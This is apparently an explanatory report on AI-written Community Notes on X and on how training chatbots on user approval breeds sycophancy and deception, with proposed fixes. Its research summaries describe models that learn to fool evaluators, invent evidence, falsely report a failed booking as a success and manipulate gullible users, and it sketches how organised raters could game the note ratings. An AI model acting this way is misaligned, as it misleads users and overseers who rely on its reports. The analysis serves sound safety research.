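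The accuracy of displayed notes also doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Suppose 90% of all proposed notes are accurate and 15% of the accurate ones reach helpful status. If 10% of the inaccurate ones did too, 93% of the displayed notes would be accurate, compared with 90% without any rating. To reach 97%, raters would have to let through only about 4% of the inaccurate ones. But the displayed notes would also be 97% accurate if 97% of proposed notes were accurate and raters couldn't tell which ones were. To measure the ratings' effect, someone would have to check the rejected and undecided notes as well.

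Such a check is feasible because the notes are public. If experts examined a random sample of 400 displayed AI notes and found 97% accurate, the margin of error would be less than two percentage points. The experts should not know who wrote each note, and they should record harmless errors separately from misleading ones. A second sample a year later would show whether training on ratings was making the notes more or less accurate.

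The question has become more urgent because a few programs write so many of the notes. An early analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In the first three weeks of May 2026, the share from eight AI contributors was 50.3%, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. Some of those eight may belong to X's program, which uses several accounts. Volunteers make different mistakes from one another, whereas a fault in one program can appear in thousands of notes before anyone recognises the pattern.

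AI writers don't seem to have driven people away from writing notes so far. R Street found that people kept writing about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew. Indicator reports that the number of people writing notes each month fell 8.4% in 2025, but AI writers were active only for the last few months of that year. Miller and colleagues point out that 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human proposal, and infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. That may be true, but many of those people may never have planned to write one.

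### Missing notes, late notes and organised raters

Even perfectly accurate notes would correct only some of X's false posts. The largest set of posts that X offers to AI writers accounts for 8.1% of all views on the platform. It includes 73.4% of the posts on which a human note reached helpful status, but that share falls to 55.8% after the Community Writer discards posts it considers unpromising. This filtering is a sensible way to save raters' time, but it also steers the program away from posts on which people are unlikely to agree, and those can include important false claims.

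Bridging leaves some of those posts uncorrected by design. If the two sides can't agree on any note, X shows none, even when one of the proposals is true. Keith Coleman, who leads the project, argues in the interview with Baxter and colleagues that a correct note won't inform people who consider it unfair and may reduce trust in the whole system. This is a reasonable rule for persuading readers, but it means that a missing note isn't evidence that a post is true. De and colleagues cite research showing that notes tend to appear on topics that are easier to check.

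The notes that do appear are less useful because they come late. In June 2026, the median post was about three hours old when it entered the largest set of posts available to AI writers, and ten hours old when it entered the smallest, which contains the posts with the most requests for a note. In R Street's data, the median time from writing a note to a verdict was about six hours. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. As a hypothetical example, if 70% of a post's reposts had happened before the note appeared, a 46% drop in the rest would prevent only about 14% of the total.

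AI can reduce the delay from writing notes. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But AI can't make people rate notes faster. In R Street's data, 71.5% of AI-proposed notes and 79.5% of human-proposed ones were undecided, so there are now more drafts than volunteers have time to rate.

A shortage of raters also makes organised voting easier. A group that openly supports one side gains little by voting for its own notes, because the algorithm attributes its votes to viewpoint. Blocking a note takes less effort. In the invented scoring example, a note that 45 left-leaning and 5 right-leaning people all rate helpful has a helpfulness of 0.5, ignoring the pull towards zero. If five more right-leaning accounts then rate it unhelpful, the average on the right falls to 0.5 and the note's helpfulness to 0.25.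 With a cut-off of 0.40, the note would disappear, although 91% of its ratings are favourable.

The real program has safeguards that this calculation leaves out, and the five accounts would first need rating histories that placed them on the right. To get a false note displayed, attackers would need accounts with a record of disagreeing with each other, which takes longer to build. De and colleagues nevertheless cite research showing that biased raters can manipulate the system. Researchers can use the public data to find such groups, but the groups can also use it to plan.

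The Community Writer's deletion of its own notes may be easier to manipulate. The program checks each of its notes every minute and can delete one after only three or four ratings if the confidence of its prediction is high enough. A few hostile raters who arrive early could therefore get a true note deleted before most people can judge it.

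## Does training AI on user approval make it more accurate or more convincing?

X's Community Writer uses a model to draft notes, which X trained on what people had found helpful. Chatbot developers use a similar method to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. If a developer trained its chatbot on the Pennsylvania voter's thumbs-up, answers like the one with the wrong deadline would become slightly more likely for all its users.

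### From votes to a trained model

The usual way to train AI on user approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People pick the better of two answers, or give single answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer uses these judgments to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores new answers by predicting how much people would like them. Many reward models use the same Bradley–Terry formula as Arena's leaderboard. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

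A reward model costs less than asking people every time, but it can only learn from what they noticed.

Developers usually limit how far this training can move a chatbot from its starting point. With the standard limit and perfect optimisation, the result for any question is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 100%. β sets the strength of the limit, and a smaller β means stronger training.

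Suppose a chatbot gives an accurate answer about the ballot deadline 60% of the time and a plausible wrong one 40% of the time. The accurate answer gets a reward of 0.70. The wrong one sounds more certain and gets 0.75. At β = 0.05, the difference in reward multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(0.05 / 0.05), or about 2.7, which raises its probability from 40% to 64%. The last column of this table shows the result if the two rewards were swapped.

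| Training | Chance of the wrong answer if it scores 0.05 higher | Chance of the wrong answer if the accurate one scores 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| β = 0.05 | 64% | 20% |
| β = 0.02 | 89% | 5% |

So the same procedure can make a chatbot more or less accurate, depending on whether accurate or inaccurate answers score higher. Strong training turns even a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

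### When does training increase agreement with errors?

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when RLHF makes it more common. They consider questions that reveal a user's false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Their main theorem implies that training increases agreement on a question if and only if the average of exp(reward/β) is higher for the agreeing answers than for the correcting ones. (Their β is the inverse of this one, so a larger β in their paper means stronger training.)

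With weak training, this condition reduces to comparing average rewards. With strong training, a few very high scores can outweigh all the others. For example, if every correction gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers get 0 and the tenth, an unusually persuasive one, gets 3, corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.3. If 40% of answers agree with the user before training, that share falls to 35% with weak training (β = 2) but rises to 79% with strong training (β = 0.5). A developer who saw weak training reduce sycophancy therefore couldn't assume that more of the same training would reduce it further.

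Approval training does the most damage where the chatbot was already unsure. If it had initially given the wrong answer in the ballot example 1% of the time instead of 40%, training at β = 0.05 would have raised that rate only to 2.7%.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the rewards back to the raters. When the reward model can fit people's preferences exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections if the log-odds of raters choosing them are positive on average. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it loses 99% of the time. Raters pick the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons, yet the average log-odds slightly favour the correction, because the one lopsided loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. Raters who usually prefer agreement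 can therefore still train a model away from it if they reject the worst agreeing answers consistently enough.

The researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement by having a language model write, for each factual question, 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. A model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it, so the minority of questions where the reward favours agreement can outweigh the rest.

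The language model wrote these answers under instructions to agree or disagree, so they may differ from what a chatbot would say unprompted. The theorems also assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. But the test supports the central prediction that the direction of the reward gap determines the direction of the change.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that the effect is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because an independent rater may not share that person's mistake. If they are right, thumbs-up data from ordinary users would be a riskier training signal than votes from hired raters, though it is much cheaper to collect.

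### Sycophancy in chatbots

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often dropped a correct answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also commented more positively on an argument if the user claimed to like it. When a user attributed a poem to the wrong poet, they repeated the error in their analysis, even though they could identify the real poet if asked.

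These models are long out of date, but the researchers' analysis of the training data is still relevant. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic, had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and being truthful also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so the raters had only a mild preference for agreement, though the ballot example shows that a mild preference can be enough.

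As Sharma and colleagues selected answers more strongly with the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The selected answers were less truthful than those the same reward model chose when the researchers added a request for truthful responses to the conversation it was scoring.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, October 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Before the models were trained to act as assistants, they largely did not give up a stated answer when the user objected, but every version after that training did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later versions abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. But assistant training includes imitating example answers as well as training on preferences,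 so this timing doesn't prove that approval caused the behaviour. The study also describes a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

Sycophancy is hard to measure. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed the common tests and found that none measured how people perceive the behaviour. They also point out that asking "Are you sure?" can't separate sycophancy from a general lack of robustness. A model that changes its answer after any interruption would fail this test even if it didn't favour the user's view.

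### Evaluators who were easier to fool

Testing whether approval training leaves people worse at judging answers requires human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They paid 35 people to judge the answers and ten computing students to judge the programs. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

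Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on votes from Arena. This table shows how the training affected evaluators.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
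| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval did not come from more correct answers. In the first row, the detection rate fell from 59% to about 35%. That drop is enough to cut complaints by two-fifths even with no gain in accuracy. After the training, evaluators in that group misjudged 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than chance.

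The trained models' mistakes were harder to see. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, or supported its choice with irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests evaluators thought to run. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of that set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

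In the programming experiment, the reward came from passing two easy tests, not directly from human approval. Wen and colleagues chose those tests to imitate how evaluators check programs, and the test results matched evaluators' judgments almost as well as those judgments matched each other. The experiment shows the danger of training against any weak check, whether a person or a machine carries it out.

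Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against a passage thousands of words long, and ten minutes to check a program. With more time, they would presumably have caught more errors. This makes the study weaker evidence about careful experts, but it is less of a problem for applying the results to chatbot users, who seldom spend three minutes checking an answer. The models' size is a more serious limitation. Each had about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which was small even at the time.

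When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The researchers also tried a method meant to detect deception from a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these models it did little better than guessing.

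### Learning whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from users simulated by another language model. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but its booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad feedback when told about it. Over several rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. A real customer might not discover the lie until they reached the airport, long after giving feedback.

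In another scenario, the chatbot advised people who were tempted by things like drug use or theft. Most simulated users rewarded sensible advice, but a few were gullible and rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what they had said about themselves and to encourage only them. A developer could easily miss this, since a random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including no gullible users (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

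The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the data worked somewhat better, but the resulting model sometimes manipulated users in subtler ways.

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to be vulnerable, and they concede that one of their scenarios was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what a model could learn from such feedback, not how often real users give it. They argue that a small minority of vulnerable users would be enough for a model to learn the behaviour. A company would also normally combine thumbs-up data with other rewards, which might limit the behaviour but can also fail.

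### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

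OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

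This is the best-known real-world case of approval training going wrong, but the update changed several things at once, and OpenAI can't be sure how much each contributed. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs-up reward.

It is clearer why OpenAI's checks missed the model's sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But this trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up rates, preferences and usage, so it had the same weakness as the reward it was supposed to test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions. It later promised to add such tests and to let problems of this kind block a release even when user trials look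 good.

Later research suggests that users like this behaviour. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which sycophantic advice made people more certain they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. The same people rated sycophantic models as better and trusted them more. In that situation, collecting more votes would only strengthen a developer's incentive to do harm.

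### Unstable choices and biased scores

Two studies from March 2026 examined earlier parts of the training process, the raters and the reward models. In Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these cases, participants did not object, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

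The 91% isn't an error rate for training data, because Wu switched the answers after people had chosen, which no real developer does. The page also no longer showed both answers side by side, and someone who can't recall which of two similar texts they preferred may still have had a good reason at the time. Still, the result suggests that many of these preferences are weak, and that a rater's written explanation is poor evidence of why they chose an answer.

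Wu then tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered its accuracy at predicting people's choices by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would hardly notice. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, falling by half when about 16% of labels were wrong for one model and 33% for a larger one. When half the labels were reversed, so that they carried no information, the reward model relied more heavily on answer length. The answers it chose were no better than random ones, but their scores still rose as it was given more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only the reward would have believed that the system was improving.

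Random mistakes like these weaken the signal, but a consistent bias is worse because it points training in the wrong direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested for such biases in five public reward models, including one that led a major reward-model benchmark. The test used only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time.

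The reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, because they often scored a direct wrong answer above a hesitant right one. All five scored a confident wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn not to warn readers when it is unsure.

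Developers of newer reward models tried to remove the bias towards long answers, but several of those models instead penalised correct answers for being long.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Training on user approval teaches models false confidence, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary tests do too, even though they check answers against the truth. Most tests don't penalise wrong answers, so training a model to do well on them trains it to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also concludes that the best strategy under this grading is to always answer.

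Penalizing wrong answers corrects this. If a test subtracts t/(1 − t) points for each error, answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points, so a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

Kalai and colleagues want the field to change how the main benchmarks are scored instead of adding new tests for made-up statements. One extra test that rewards caution would have little influence while the tests that dominate leaderboards still reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which competes on those leaderboards. The four also argue that some false statements arise earlier, when a model first learns from text and can't distinguish certain falsehoods from facts. Better scoring can teach a model to withhold those statements but can't supply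 the missing knowledge.

A single threshold doesn't suit every question. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a reward that covers all thresholds at once. The model gives an answer and a confidence p, and one version of the reward is

reward = v − (p − v)²

where v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and the same answer with 10% confidence scores −0.01. A model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right, and a product can then hide any answer below the level of confidence that the situation requires. The training still needs someone to know which answers are right.

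### Where approval works and what corrections achieve

Approval is some evidence of accuracy when people can check the result. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and its staff monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the days before they withdrew the GPT-4o update. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, correcting the user received a higher reward on most questions.

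A simple calculation shows how much raters need to notice. Suppose they compare a right answer with a wrong one. With probability d they notice the error and choose the right answer. Otherwise they choose the wrong one with probability w, which is above 50% if it reads better. The right answer then wins most comparisons when

d > 1 − 1 / (2w)

If wrong answers are no more attractive than right ones, raters' votes favor accuracy as long as they notice any errors at all. If raters who miss an error prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time, they need to notice more than about 17% of errors, and if they prefer it 80% of the time, they need to notice more than 37.5%. So fairly careless raters can still improve a chatbot whose errors aren't especially convincing. But training can change the share of errors raters notice. In the first experiment by Wen and colleagues, it fell from 59% to 35%, which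 is just below the 37.5% threshold. Training on new votes would then make the model less accurate. The 80% figure is invented, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged single answers instead of pairs, but the example shows why a signal that worked in an early round of training may stop working later.

Developers can also correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the ballot example, if the voter had suggested the wrong date himself, the penalty would be 0.05, equal to the wrong answer's advantage. The wrong answer's probability would stay at 40%, so the correction keeps training from reducing accuracy but doesn't improve it. It also requires both a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with the user and a set of training questions on which the developer knows the user is wrong. The researchers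 haven't tested their version, although they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

Fein and colleagues tested a different correction. They located the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponds to a bias, such as a dislike of hedging, and removed it before the model calculated its score. In one reward model, the correlation between the confidence it preferred in an answer and its own correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39. In the oldest model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, removing the length bias raised the share of correct choices only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The researchers couldn't reduce sycophantic agreement with users' mistakes without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing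 other problems.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got larger improvements on personal advice by replacing the user's approval altogether. In their method, a model lists the other people the user's plan would affect, then simulates whether they and the user would each accept a given answer. Training favours answers that none of them would reject. The ideal value in every row of this table is zero.

| Measure of sycophancy | Before | After |
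|---|---|---|
| Endorses a stated plan to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Sides with a user whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Excuses both sides when each tells its version of a conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Gap between the model's and people's rates of endorsing the user, on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

The researchers used another AI model to judge the answers, trained a separate version for each kind of question, and worked mostly with small models. The rates in the second and third rows are still high. The method also doesn't transfer easily to facts. A simulated neighbour can object to a plan that would hurt her, but she doesn't know Pennsylvania's deadline for ballot requests any better than the voter does.

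Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't remove the problem either. Wu asked 15 language models to compare answers, then explicitly pressured them to change their judgments. Among the 13 models with valid results, the median model did so 91.4% of the time. Such pressure can't change the result of a check on something outside the conversation, such as whether a program passes a thorough set of tests. Wen and colleagues' comparison suggests that rewards based on this kind of check can produce a more accurate and less misleading model, but most questions people ask chatbots have no such test.

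## How can feedback be made to follow accuracy when readers cannot judge it?

Developers can establish the truth about some answers and use those to estimate how good the rest are, even without a test for every question. A county election official would need only a minute to see that the Pennsylvania answer was wrong, but no company could pay her to read every answer about ballots. Developers can find out which answers are right by asking experts, planting errors themselves, or checking answers against later events. They can also try to judge answers without knowing the truth, by comparing raters with one another or asking a second AI.

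### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, experts check answers drawn by chance from the ones users actually received. If they check 200 answers and find 40 wrong, the estimated error rate is 20%, and the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 200) ≈ 0.055

The true rate is therefore probably within about 5.5 points of 20%, whether the system wrote ten thousand answers that month or ten billion. Halving that margin would require checking 800 answers. Complaints can't provide such an estimate, as the earlier comparison of systems A and B showed.

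A small audit can miss rare but dangerous mistakes, just as a small sample could miss the few gullible users in Williams and colleagues' simulation. Auditors can therefore check more answers about medicine or voting, as long as they weight each topic by its actual share of use when calculating the overall error rate.

A larger audit could also measure how well a thumbs-up predicts accuracy on each topic. Suppose answers about films were right 95% of the time when they had a thumbs-up and 70% of the time when they didn't, while answers about voting were right 80% of the time either way. The developer could then use thumbs-ups as a reward for answers about films but not about voting.

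All of this assumes that the experts are right. If they overlook a quarter of the errors, a true rate of 20% looks like 15%. Two experts who check the same answers separately can estimate how many errors they missed. Suppose the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 28, and 21 are on both lists. The second expert caught 21 of the first one's 30, or 70%, so her 28 are probably about 70% of all the errors, which puts the total at about 40. But this works only if the two experts miss errors independently. If some errors are so well hidden that both miss them, the estimate is too low, and training on approval can produce such errors.

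### Planting known errors

A developer can also plant errors to measure what share readers catch. If readers flag 20 of 100 planted errors, they may flag about a fifth of the real ones too. If they also flag 40 of every 1,000 ordinary answers, the estimate is 200 real errors per 1,000 answers (40 / 0.20). A simple count of complaints can't provide this estimate because it leaves out the errors that readers miss or don't report.

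With only 100 planted errors, the share that readers flag could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%, so the estimate ranges from about 140 to 330 errors. It also assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. If readers flag only a tenth of the real ones, there are 400. Finally, it assumes that false flags are rare. If four-fifths of these 40 flags were false, roughly as in the earlier calculation based on Steyvers and colleagues' results, the eight correct flags would imply only 40 real errors.

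Checking flagged answers before counting them solves the problem of false flags. Planting realistic errors is harder. A developer could reuse the system's own mistakes that auditors found, but that leaves out the ones they missed. The developer also needs to repeat the test after each round of training, because training on approval can lower the detection rate, as it did in Wen and colleagues' study.

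Nobody should plant a wrong ballot deadline in an answer to a real voter. It is safer to test paid raters and tell them the truth afterwards, but people who know that some answers contain planted errors probably look harder than ordinary readers do. Using the raters' detection rate to estimate total errors from the public's complaints would therefore make the system look more accurate than it is.

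### Waiting for the outcome

The Pennsylvania voter would probably have rated his answer differently after the county office turned down his request. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting feedback at that point. A rating given right after a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen. The chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating, but it can't change a result the user has already seen.

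Real outcomes can take months, and it would be unethical to let people come to harm to test advice. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcomes. A language model plays a customer who talks to a shopping chatbot and decides what to buy. The same model then works out whether the purchase meets the customer's needs. The evaluator, also a language model in the main experiments, sees that result before choosing the better of two conversations. The chatbot trains on those choices.

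In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did. The one trained on ratings given in hindsight told the customer that none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two chatbots and rate it both before and after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. In the table, utility is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price.

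| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, judged by whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The training also seemed to carry over to other subjects. The hindsight model scored 0.50 on a general test for made-up statements, compared with 0.43 for the model trained on immediate ratings.

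Both chatbots used a small model, and the shopping task conveniently came with a table of what each product really offered. For a ballot deadline, the simulating model would need the correct date. If it had the same wrong date as the chatbot, the imaginary voter would get his ballot and the evaluator would reward the answer. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot gains nothing by distorting an outcome that the simulation generates independently of its answer. That removes a reason to deceive, but it doesn't correct a mistake that both models share.

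Where real outcomes exist, feedback can be based on them instead of on readers' judgment. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives stock recommendations and weather forecasts as examples, because anyone can later compare them with prices and the weather. Other outcomes include failed software tests, returned products, and election offices' decisions to accept or reject requests. AI agents can also use such results. *ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of real events to agents. In one version, the agent receives a report at the end of each simulated day that lists its commitments, what then happened, and statistics such as how many false alarms it raised.

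Outcomes may also be private, come too late to influence the rater, or depend on the rating itself. For example, only a product's owner knows how often it breaks down. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser illustrate the last problem with an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate and so make the outcome agree with her own low rating. Similarly, a chatbot that talks a user out of applying for a job avoids being tested, because it will never receive a rejection as feedback.

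### Scoring raters against one another

When there is no outcome to check ratings against, a company could pay raters for agreeing with each other, but that would discourage them from honestly reporting a minority view. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser instead propose peer prediction, which pays a rater according to how well her report predicts another rater's. Their example is about products, but the same numbers can apply to AI answers.

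Suppose half of all answers are accurate. A careful reader finds an accurate answer convincing 85% of the time and an inaccurate one 45% of the time. If she doubts an answer, it is probably inaccurate, but there is still a 54% chance that the next reader will find it convincing. A reader paid only for agreeing with the next reader would therefore hide her doubts.

Under peer prediction, the company turns a reader's report into a forecast of what the next reader will say. A report of "doubtful" implies a 54% chance that the next reader will say "convincing", and a report of "convincing" implies a 71% chance. The first reader's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next reader's actual report. This table shows the scores of a reader who has doubts.

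| Her report | Next reader says "convincing" (54%) | Next reader says "doubtful" (46%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doubtful" (honest) | −0.62 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| "Convincing" (false) | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

A reader earns more on average by reporting honestly, because a false report commits her to an overconfident forecast. This also holds for a reader who was convinced, who averages −0.60 by saying so and −0.66 by lying. The company can add a constant to make the payments positive. It doesn't need to know which answers are accurate, but it does need good estimates of the probabilities, which might come from past ratings.

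Honesty is a reader's best choice only if she expects the others to be honest. If everyone presses "convincing" without reading anything, each reader scores −0.34 every time, which is higher than the average of about −0.63 for honest readers. Someone who reported doubts while the others kept pressing "convincing" would score −0.62, so nobody has a reason to do it. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser acknowledge that raters could collude for higher payments. In this example they could do so without talking to each other, because a lazy rater could guess that the others were being lazy too.

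Honest reports may not help either if readers can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If readers found 65% of right answers and 65% of wrong answers convincing, one reader's opinion would not help predict the next reader's, and honest and dishonest reports would earn the same. Readers could still earn more by reporting something else they all notice, such as whether an answer has citations. Their reports would then predict one another well but would be a poor measure of accuracy.

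Researchers have also applied peer prediction to AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 across 85 subject areas. The larger models got higher scores, and scores were higher in areas where the models were more accurate. This suggests that the method can rank models without an answer key. But the three models come from one family and may share false beliefs, which would help them predict each other.

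The company can use the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, without knowing the probabilities in advance. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The scoring rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

Suppose 100 people judge the chatbot's answer about the ballot deadline. Sixty say it is right and expect 20% of people to say it is wrong. Forty say it is wrong and expect only 30% to agree with them, since they know the mistake is easy to make. On average, people predict that 24% will say "wrong", but 40% do. "Wrong" is therefore surprisingly common and earns the higher score, although most people chose "right".

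Prelec and two colleagues later used the same idea to pick answers instead of paying people. MIT News reports that the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. The payment scheme also has some support. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to know the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. This tested whether people were honest about what they knew, and honesty is easier to elicit than knowledge people don't have.

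No scoring rule can extract the deadline if nobody knows it. A small group can also make a false answer more common than raters predicted, which leads the method to pick it. Suppose 90 people say that a correct answer is right and expect 10% of raters to call it wrong, while ten organised raters call it wrong and predict that only 1% will do so. The average prediction for "wrong" is 9.1%, but the actual share is 10%, so the method picks "wrong". The ten would lose points for their bad predictions, but they might not mind if they wanted to discredit the answer.

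### Do people judge better with AI help?

AI can make checking easier by showing people where to look. For example, a critic model might flag that the county's calendar gives an earlier deadline, and an automated fact-checker might find the calendar page, so a person only has to compare two dates. But a critic that flags everything, as Pradhan and Goley's models did when they reviewed single claims, wastes people's time and casts doubt on good answers.

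Debate adds an AI that argues for the other side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it in experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Some then saw two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements in three short turns each. Others had a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned statement, which could be the false one.

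Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With the single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. These changes overstate the evidence that debate works better than a single adviser, because the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. Its final lead was about nine points, which could easily be chance, since the percentages fit groups of only about 92 and 80 people. People who read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

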